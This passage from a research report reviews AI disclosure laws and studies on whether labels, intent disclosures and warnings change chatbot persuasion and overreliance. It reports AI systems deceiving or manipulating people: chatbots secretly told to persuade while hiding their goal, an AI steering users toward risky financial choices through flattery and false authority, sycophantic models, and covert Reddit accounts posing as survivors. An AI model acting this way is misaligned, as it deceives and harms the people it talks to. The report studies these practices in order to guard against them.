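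| **Tennessee**, Public Chapter 647 | The public | Posing as a qualified mental health professional | Output |
| **China**, Interim Measures | Everyone | Inducing dependence; manipulation; obstructing exit | Effect and design |
| **China**, Interim Measures | Minors | Virtual relatives and partners | Design |

New York's output test gives companies the least room to argue about their intentions. But it misses causes of dependence other than what a chatbot says, such as the constant availability and unlimited tolerance that heavy users valued in Manoli and colleagues' study. A chatbot could offer both without claiming to have feelings, and still satisfy most of New York's list.

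China's effect test could apply to that chatbot if a user became dependent on it. But a regulator would then have to show that the service, and not the loneliness that led the person to it, caused the dependence. Under the duty not to aim at dependence, a regulator can avoid this problem if internal documents show that dependence was the company's goal. But a company that only tries to maximise the time people spend on its app may never write down such a goal.

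### Voices and faces

Like the EU's AI Act, these laws let a company give its AI companion a photorealistic face and a voice that sighs, as long as the company follows the other rules.

New York has the best legal route to restricting lifelike chatbot faces and voices for minors. The attorney general can add any design feature that "simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship" to the list of restricted features, and could try to add a lifelike face or voice. The office might not need a new regulation, since it could argue that a voice with audible breathing already suggests the chatbot is alive. That argument is weaker if the voice keeps saying it is an AI.

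China may regulate human-like appearance separately. Duan, Wang and colleagues (段, 王, 2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the Cyberspace Administration of China was consulting on draft rules for digital virtual humans in the spring of 2026. They say the draft fills a gap between the rules for chatbots and those for physical robots.

### Three sentences under four laws

The table shows whether the behaviour rules in New York, Washington, California and China would allow a companion app to say three things to a user it has verified as an adult and to one it has verified as fifteen. The answers are for August 2027, when all four laws will be in force.

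| What the chatbot says | New York | Washington | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a real woman, typing to you from Ohio." | Forbidden with the minor | Forbidden with both | Forbidden with the minor | Probably forbidden with both |
| "Please don't go. I'm so lonely without you." | Forbidden with the minor | Forbidden with the minor | Forbidden with the minor | Forbidden with both once they have asked to leave |
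| "You've been so brave. How do you feel about the breakup today?" | Forbidden with the minor | Probably allowed | Allowed with the minor if a parent has turned on memory | Probably allowed |

Washington and California require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their AI systems from producing the forbidden sentence, so a single occurrence may not break the law.

Only Washington expressly protects the adult from the character's false claim to be a woman in Ohio. In California, SB 243 might require a notice but would not stop the character from making the claim. China's rules do not expressly ban claiming to be human, but a provider that let its chatbot do so would struggle to show that it had effectively told users they were dealing with AI.

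The chatbot's plea to stay breaks several rules. In New York, it counts as both an emotional appeal and a claim to human emotion. Washington's text specifically covers simulating loneliness when a user tries to leave, and California's covers both claiming the feeling and discouraging a break. Verified adults in all three states can still receive the message, even nightly.

The laws differ most on the question about the breakup. Suppose the user mentioned the breakup last week and has not raised it today. In New York the chatbot would be using old personal information and asking an unprompted emotional question, and "so brave" might count as flattery. Washington would probably allow the sentence unless the company had designed the praise to create attachment. In China it would be a problem only if it were part of a pattern that induced dependence or came from a virtual boyfriend talking to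 the minor.

New York's legislature decided that a chatbot should not act as a child's friend, even when the question it asks is kind. A good friend might ask the same question, and a fifteen-year-old who has told nobody else about the breakup might be glad of it.

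## Does telling people that they are talking to an AI make it less persuasive?

People learn something new from an identity disclosure only if they thought the AI was human or weren't sure. The number of such people depends on where they encounter the AI.

### Can people tell AI from humans?

In a text chat, people often fail to spot an AI that is trying to pass as human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, 73% of the time, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA 23% of the time.

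GPT-4.5 passed as human this often only when it was given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it was told to convince the judge that it was human but given no persona, it succeeded 36% of the time. Customers typing to an ordinary company chatbot are therefore more likely to notice that it is an AI than the judges who faced the persona were. But anyone running a covert campaign can write a persona in a few sentences.

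*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a test in Finnish. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 completed games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that people could reliably spot the AI.

The evidence on voices is more mixed. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 listeners short clips, half of them real voices and half AI copies of real people's voices. Listeners recognised 61% of the copies as AI and 67% of the real voices as real, when guessing would have given 50%. They did better with longer clips. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in tests from October 2024 that copied voices could sound as real as human ones, but they had removed breaths and hesitations from both kinds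 of recording, which took away some of the clues.

Holding a conversation is harder for an AI than reading out a sentence. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine AI voice systems and asked 397 others to judge whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, the judges had mistaken the systems for humans only 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' replies made sense, but their rhythm was too regular and they lacked fillers such as "um", which Google had added to Duplex to make it sound more human.

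These judges were listening for a machine, and the systems they heard are now more than a year old. A hairdresser who answers the phone during a haircut isn't trying to work out whether the caller is a machine, and might miss what the judges caught.

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and the researchers had told nobody. Some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results. The experiment does show that AI accounts can argue with people on a busy forum for months without most of them realising. It could not have shown whether a label would have made the comments less persuasive,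 because the researchers never told a comparison group about the AI.

### One chatbot, three notices

The most direct test of a notice like the one in Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the rule took effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom to rate their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted with an AI that argued for the policy and rated their support again.

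The chatbot ran on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Terra. It had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal. Everyone had to complete at least two rounds of conversation and could complete up to six. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, which differed only in the notice they saw.

| Group | What people saw | Average shift towards the policy |
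|---|---|---|
| **No notice** | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
| **AI label** | A card saying that the other party was an AI chatbot and not a person, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points |
| **AI label and intent disclosure** | The same card, plus the policy the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and the fact that it would hide its goal; then a banner saying it was "instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

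The AI label made no detectable difference, but the intent disclosure halved the chatbot's effect. The reduction appeared in the estimates for all 60 policies, so a few unusual topics do not explain it.

### How sure is the finding that the label did nothing?

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out effects above a certain size. Before collecting data, they set limits of 3.7 points in either direction. They could reject both the claim that the label reduced persuasion by at least that much and the claim that it increased persuasion by at least that much.

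After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers estimated that the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points. The range of effects that fit the data (the 90% confidence interval) runs from about −2.0 to 2.1 points, entirely within the limits.

The limits were generous, because losing 3.7 of 12.6 points would mean losing almost 30% of the effect, which would matter to a campaign. But the confidence interval is narrower than the limits, so the label probably reduced persuasion by no more than about two points, or a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

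A likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers asked people whom they had been talking to, 98% to 99% in every group said an AI chatbot, including the group with no label. Almost 30% of that group even mistakenly remembered seeing a label. People in the other groups are unlikely to have overlooked the label, because they had to keep the card open for ten seconds and 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards.

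### What the experiment leaves open

The intent disclosure told people the chatbot's goal, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate the effects of these pieces of information. The instruction to hide the goal sounds the most sinister. A campaign that let its chatbot be open about its goal would have no such instruction to disclose, so its notice might reduce persuasion by less.

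The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier study had found chatbots especially persuasive. This made it easier to see whether a notice reduced the effect, but the chatbot would probably change people's opinions less on an average policy. They tested one model with one style of argument, only in the United Kingdom, and measured opinions straight after a single conversation. People who saw an intent disclosure every day might stop paying attention to it.

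The experiment could not detect whether a label drives people away, because participants could not close the chat before the second round without leaving the study. In real life, people might ignore a message as soon as they saw that it came from an AI, so a label could reduce a campaign's influence even if it made the message no less persuasive to those who kept reading.

People may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded, and may report a smaller change on the slider than actually occurred. This could explain part of the difference between 13.1 and 6.3 points, though nobody knows how much.

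### Labels that do tell people something new

If the label failed only because people already knew they were talking to an AI, it might still work when they don't know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with written messages in 2024, in a study published as *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written it, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

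Without a label, 39% of people thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 95% believed an AI had written it, but the label did not make the message less persuasive. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points.

The wording of the label may have made the message more persuasive. "Expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated", and readers might have trusted the expertise enough to offset any doubts about the AI. Gallegos and colleagues also chose little-discussed policies on which people had weak opinions, and corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. Among older people, the message was about three points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

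Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this in live conversations. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

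But "expert" does not clearly mean a human. In comments at the end, only 45% of people in the expert group clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The others did not write enough to tell. This ambiguity would tend to hide any difference between the groups, although the results stayed the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

A later experiment, unlike that of Boissin and colleagues, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine and had a chatbot argue against a Covid conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and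 added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and by about 13 points among those who thought it was a person.

Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected people to feel less threatened by a machine and to see it as more neutral, but people saw the supposed human as more neutral. Because their prediction was wrong, it is less likely that they found the difference because they were looking for it. However, they excluded 87 people who had doubts about the supposed human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded people were similar in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not measure how suspicious people were in general.

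Earlier research was also divided. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments much less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. In another, the label made little difference to how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality. The topic may explain some of the disagreement, since people may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health than when it is college sport.

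### A simple calculation

A rough formula, used here only as an illustration, helps to explain these results:

*average effect of a label = share of people it informs × average change in each person it informs*

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at most about 2% of people could have learned anything from the label, so even a large change in each of them would barely have moved the average. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the label raised the share of people who thought an AI had written the message from 31% to 95%, so it informed about 64%. The average effect was still close to zero, so learning about the AI must have had only a small effect on the people the label informed. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval for the average effect by 0.64 suggests that learning this reduced persuasion among them by less than three points on average.

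The table applies the formula to three settings. The 2% comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and the 31% from the most convincing voice system that Li and colleagues tested. The 90% is an invented figure for a forum where hardly anyone suspects an AI. The six-point change is roughly the difference that Ballot and colleagues found, and the one-point change is an invented alternative.

| Setting | Share of people the label informs | Average effect if each is persuaded 6 points less | Average effect if each is persuaded 1 point less |
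|---|---|---|---|
| **Open chatbot** | 2% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| **Phone call** | 31% | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| **Covert forum account** | 90% | 5.4 points | 0.9 points |

A label will matter in phone calls or on social media only if many people are mistaken or unsure about whether they are dealing with an AI. They must also notice the label, believe it, and care enough to respond differently. There is good evidence that many people are mistaken or unsure when they read text, and less evidence for voices. People may care enough when the subject is sensitive, such as health, but they did not seem to when they read Gallegos and colleagues' policy messages.

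The formula assumes that a label has no effect on people who already know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support this for persuasion, because nearly everyone in their experiment knew and the label had no clear effect on them. The formula also leaves out people who hang up or scroll past, and any effect of the label on whether people cooperate or rely on advice.

Labels would reduce persuasion most where persuaders have the strongest reason to leave them off. Someone running fake accounts on a forum could lose much of their influence by labelling them, whereas a bank loses almost nothing by labelling the chatbot on its website.

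### Why knowing the intent makes a difference

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result through persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how they are doing it. The idea comes from a model of advertising that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Suppose a friend recommends a phone, and you then find out that the shop pays her a commission. You will probably reconsider her praise and start looking for what she left out.

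The label "This is an AI" gives people no such reason to reconsider, because an AI could be offering neutral help or pushing a policy. The label on its own did not raise persuasion knowledge. People who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge than those who saw only the AI label. They also reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and 15.5% openly disagreed with it in the chat, about twice the share in the other groups. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative but were not significantly angrier.

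This fits the theory, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured people's awareness after the second opinion rating, so they can't show that the awareness caused the resistance. Even people who saw no intent disclosure tended to agree, by the end, that the chatbot had tried to influence them. Perhaps they realised this only after the arguments had already persuaded them. If so, an intent disclosure may help mainly because it comes before the arguments.

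A warning in the middle of a conversation can also work, at least in a laboratory. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing their money. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions, using tactics like flattery and false authority. Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the others, a program called DISARM interrupted after the AI's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then marked each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the manipulative phrase, how it worked and its hidden aim.

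The DISARM warning reduced how far people's beliefs moved in the direction the AI was pushing by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. Everyone had come to talk to an AI, so learning that it was one did not cause the difference. Even after the warning, about 39% of users' messages were ordinary, cooperative replies. Users challenged the AI's claims about six times as often as its motives.

The reduction is larger than the one from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, but the two experiments are hard to compare. DISARM gave people much more information, when they needed it, about an AI that was trying to harm them. Its users may also have been more eager to show that they had not fallen for a trick it had just pointed out.

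### Warnings also weaken good arguments

A notice that makes people resist a chatbot may also make them resist it when it is right. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Smith and colleagues tested whether their notices helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. Smith and colleagues could have tested this by putting the same warnings on an honest chatbot, but did not.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the chat, some people read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. The strongest warning reduced the chat's corrective effect by 28%. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, much as people did after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure,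 but they were resisting the view that most academic economists hold.

A health service that used a chatbot to answer vaccine fears might therefore convince fewer people if it had to disclose that the chatbot was meant to change their minds. The disclosure might also damage the service's reputation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A supporter of disclosure could accept these drawbacks and argue that people have a right to know.

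### Who decides what the disclosure says?

A chatbot's operator usually has to write the intent disclosure, and may lie. A campaign could describe a chatbot built to win votes as one that "provides information about local issues". People who believed this might be less guarded than if they had seen no disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise the problem and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. As a model, they suggest the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how.

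An auditor could compare the disclosure with the chatbot's written instructions if the operator kept honest records of them. But a chatbot's behaviour also depends on its training. A company could train a model to favour its own products, and the instructions for each conversation would look harmless. As Smith and colleagues point out, training can also produce manipulative habits that nobody intended, for example by rewarding a model for agreeing with users. Intent disclosures would miss these unintended habits even if every company were honest, because an operator can't disclose an intention it doesn't have.

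Ideally, software would detect manipulation from the conversation alone, without relying on the operator. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. DISARM could mark the tactics only because the researchers had made the manipulative AI choose a tactic before each reply and record its choice. When they asked another AI to find the tactics from the text, its answers hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other on the same 100 replies.

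## Does disclosure correct overtrust, and what does it cost?

A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone can still be wrong, and people who trust it too much will act on its mistakes. The European Commission hopes that telling people they are dealing with an AI will help them avoid this. But AI systems also give a lot of good advice, so a label that only made people trust them less could do more harm than good.

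*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians gave correct answers 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% of the time with help from a language model. If a label had discouraged them from using the model, they would have lost that improvement.

### Two kinds of mistake

A label may reduce overreliance (following wrong advice) but increase under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Researchers have studied under-reliance less, though *The Decision to Verify* points out that it can be just as harmful.

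To tell the two mistakes apart, an experimenter needs questions with known answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer a question, showed them an AI's advice, and let them answer again. Where the first answer differed from the advice, they measured two things:

- how often people followed the AI when its answer was better than their own
- how often people kept their own answer when the AI's was no better.

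A good marker raises the second rate without lowering the first. To see why both matter, suppose someone disagrees with an AI on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them and the person on the other 20. A label then makes the person more cautious about everything the AI says and lowers their trust in it from 8 out of 10 to 6.

| | No label | Label that causes general caution | Marker that exposes wrong answers |
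|---|---|---|---|
| **Right advice followed (out of 80)** | 72 | 56 | 72 |
| **Wrong advice followed (out of 20)** | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| **Correct final answers (out of 100)** | 76 | 66 | 82 |

With the cautionary label, the person rejects 24 right answers instead of 8 and makes ten more mistakes overall. A researcher who measured only trust, or only how often the person followed wrong advice, would still call the label a success.

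The same label would help with a worse AI. If the AI were right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, and the label changed the person's behaviour at the same rates, correct answers would rise from 41 to 56. In general, if exactly one of the two is right each time:

*change in share of correct answers = (1 − p) × b − p × a*

Here *p* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, *a* is the fall in the rate at which people follow right advice, and *b* is the same fall for wrong advice. In the example, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, so the label helps only if the AI is right in fewer than 60% of disagreements. General caution therefore does more harm as AI systems improve.

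### "This is an AI"

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple identity disclosure on 2,610 people seeking advice about a real conflict in their lives. They discussed the conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, meaning one that flatters or agrees with people even when they are wrong. It was instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable.

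Some participants saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." It made no detectable difference to how much they trusted the chatbot, how sure they were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise. A second banner warned that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered trust, but neither clearly made people less sure that they had been in the right or more willing to apologise.

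The stronger warnings may still have had a small effect. The strongest lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.16 standard deviations. It lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. The experiment also had no way to check whether participants were in the right, and some may have been.

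Doctors who know a lot about AI can still follow its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which must have taught them far more than a label could. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free ones.

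*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a label on true and invented texts. Each of the 81 participants read three short summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual they were from 0 to 10. Without a label, participants could not tell the difference, rating the false texts 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78. With a "Made with AI" banner, they rated the false texts 5.04 and the true ones 6.70.

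The banner may have helped people spot the false text, but the difference in topics could also explain the result. The true texts with a banner were about silk and matcha, while the false one was about quantum computing, which readers may have found less believable anyway. That difference also makes the experiment weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' own view that such banners make people discount accurate text, and the true texts in fact scored higher with the banner than without it.

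### "This may be wrong"

ChatGPT has long carried the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Unlike an identity disclosure, this notice addresses how reliable the answers are, so it could be useful even to someone who knows they are using an AI.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. They changed their minds 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. They ignored most of the advice even without the warning, so it had little room to reduce their reliance. The cases had no single correct diagnosis, so the trial could not show whether anyone's decisions got better or worse.

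In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), the same notice did not make a misleading article less persuasive. ChatGPT had written the article, which argued that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A longer passage explaining why AI makes mistakes lowered people's trust in AI generally, but did not significantly reduce their acceptance of the article's claims. In a second experiment, correcting the claims themselves did reduce it. The article was also about as influential when it was attributed to a human author.

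Bo and colleagues found better results for a disclaimer in an experiment with advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Below the advice, some participants saw a reminder to verify it because the AI might not know their full situation.

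On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed correct advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% without it, and resisted wrong advice 56% of the time, compared with 44%. A good marker should do both, but each person answered only two logic questions, and the reminder did not clearly help with the jars. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of the balance between good and bad reliance, across three kinds of marker. Only the reminder's effect on the logic questions was statistically significant, and it may have been due to chance. The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

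Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed such research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed evidence behind them. They also criticised researchers for rarely measuring whether people doubted an answer or tried to check it. Another warning will not help someone who already doubts an answer but has no practical way to check it.

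### What *The Transparency Trap* measured

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argued that disclaimers can even make people overconfident, because some readers take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. The study collected 378 sets of ratings from 52 people, mostly men and mostly highly educated. They read short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with no disclaimer and others with one in small type, in bold or at the top. They rated how much they trusted each text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

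The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much influence people said it had. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for the groups that saw one. A disclaimer can't influence people who never saw it, so these ratings are a poor measure of influence. Some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants similarly remembered a label they had never seen.

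The study's figures also offer little evidence of the overconfidence mentioned in its subtitle. Todkar reports average trust for each subject, but not separately for texts with and without a disclaimer. The main evidence is written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible and worth testing, but the participants made no decisions that a researcher could mark as right or wrong.

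### Showing doubt about a particular answer

A warning that appears under every answer cannot help people decide which answers to doubt, but a marker on a particular answer could if it is accurate and people understand it.

Bo and colleagues coloured words red or pink where the model had lower confidence in its choice. On the logic questions, people resisted wrong advice 62% of the time instead of 44%, but followed right advice only 52% of the time instead of 66%. The second change was not statistically significant. If both changes are real, the formula above suggests that the colouring improves final answers only when the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. The true threshold would be lower, because people who resisted wrong advice often had a wrong answer of their own. One likely problem is that the colouring marks uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about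 facts, and readers cannot tell which is which.

Uncertainty may be easier to understand when it is expressed in plain language. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

Giving sources can also reduce overtrust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations in general made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

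The physicians' experiment shows that citing sources can also increase overtrust. When physicians judged that at least one citation supported the AI's advice, those whose own answer was wrong followed correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they judged that none did. But those whose own answer was right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Some may have judged citations more generously when they already believed the answer, but a convincing citation for a wrong answer is still dangerous.

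Zhang and colleagues' most successful design, a panel showing how many of a text's claims had evidence behind them (such as "5/5"), has the same weakness. With the panel, people rated true texts at 8.08 and a false one at 3.93, a much wider gap than with the "Made with AI" banner. However, the researchers had set the panel by hand to always be correct. When they ran an automatic version on 200 AI answers, the amount of evidence it found was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, since plenty of web pages support popular misconceptions.

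Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. An airline, for example, could warn customers that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong. In an earlier experiment they cite, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three tasks. The airline would first have to find out where its chatbot fails, which takes much more work than adding a label.

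### What disclosure cost in earlier experiments

The best-known evidence on the costs of disclosure predates today's systems. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. A chatbot or a human worker, chosen at random, made each call from a tightly structured script. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed their identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

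Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Sales fell less when customers had experience with AI or when the disclosure came later. Article 50 now prevents companies in the EU from using late disclosure to protect their sales.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured cooperation instead of sales. People played a game in which two partners repeatedly choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or betray each other, as Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* explains. Bots that passed as human persuaded more people to cooperate, but cooperation fell once they revealed that they were bots. According to Speech Technology's *The Dilemma of AI Transparency*, a bot started with a strategy that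 assumed cooperation but changed it after repeated betrayals, so people's distrust made the bot less cooperative too.

The third drawback of disclosure is emotional. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the reader thought wrote it. Messages written by an AI made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. Wakslak cautioned in a statement quoted by Labroots (2024) that these effects might change over time.

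### What later research adds

Later research partly supports Yin and colleagues' finding. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports an experiment in which 84 clinical psychology graduate students rated AI-written therapy responses as more empathetic until they learned that a machine had written them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) say the wider research conflicts, with some studies finding that support from AI is unfulfilling and others that people respond to it meaningfully.

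Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that whether disclosure makes people feel less heard depends on what they already believe. The researchers asked participants how far the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for, using questions from Yin and colleagues' work. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Yin and colleagues had compared people who thought they were hearing from an AI with people who thought they were hearing from a human. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had agreed to chat with an AI system, so they had no feeling of being heard by a person for the banner to take away.

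The same reasoning probably applies to sales. The customers in Luo and colleagues' study had answered the phone to what sounded like a salesperson, so the 80% fall in purchases is a poor guide to the sales lost by labelling an ordinary website chatbot. It may not be a good guide to phone calls in 2026 either, because experience with AI reduced the effect in 2019 and many more people have that experience now.

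News readers' trust seems to depend on how detailed a disclosure is. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes an experiment with 34 readers in which a detailed account of how a newsroom had used AI lowered trust, while a one-line disclosure did not. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites another study in which readers trusted articles less when a label attributed them to AI, even though they judged the articles accurate and fair. If those judgements were correct, the label made readers undervalue good reporting.

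Researchers often call this loss of trust the "transparency dilemma". *The transparency dilemma: How AI disclosure erodes trust* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) is about people who disclose their own use of AI, so it offers little evidence about chatbots that identify themselves. Parents may think less of a teacher who admits to marking essays with AI because the admission reveals something about her own effort, whereas a chatbot that says it is an AI has no reputation for hard work to lose.

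### Do these losses count against disclosure?

Luo and colleagues blamed the fall in sales on a prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent, which would mean disclosure leads customers to turn down a good service. The lost sales cost the company money, but they are evidence of under-reliance only if customers would have been better off buying, and sales figures don't measure that. Some customers may have missed a useful product, while others may have avoided one they didn't need.

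The size of the fall also supports the argument that customers should be told. If four out of five buyers change their minds when they learn a fact, it evidently matters to them. Temple University's Fox School of Business, where Luo worked, publicised the research under the title *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*. A customer could read that title as a good reason to require disclosure. Even if customers' reasons were poor, a company does not normally get to hide a fact because it thinks people would react unreasonably.

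The cooperation experiment is a stronger argument against disclosure, because both sides lose when they fail to cooperate. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave the example of someone who waits for a human at a help desk when a bot could have solved the problem faster. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, the researchers say society will have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency.

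Speech Technology's columnist expects transparency to win in the long run because people will get over their prejudice against bots. The title of Scientific American's article suggests this could take a while. But people can only learn that bots are good partners if they know which of their partners were bots, so hiding the bots' identity would preserve the prejudice as well as the cooperation.

Emotional support is the hardest case, because the person who loses from disclosure may be lonely or distressed. If a message comforts someone only because they think another person took the trouble to write it, the comfort depends on a deception. Yet Yin and colleagues also found that the AI's messages were better at making people feel heard, so someone put off by the label could lose help. Telling people once, at the start, that they are talking to a machine at least lets them decide whether they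 want its help.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, responding to the cooperation experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), favoured a right to know in most situations, and at a minimum wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. This minimum would cover the sales calls and the emotional support, but probably not a bot that confirms a restaurant booking. The right to know is the only reason for that bot to disclose, but a short disclosure has little downside unless it makes the restaurant hang up.

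## Do robotic voices, plain faces and impersonal wording change how much people trust an AI?

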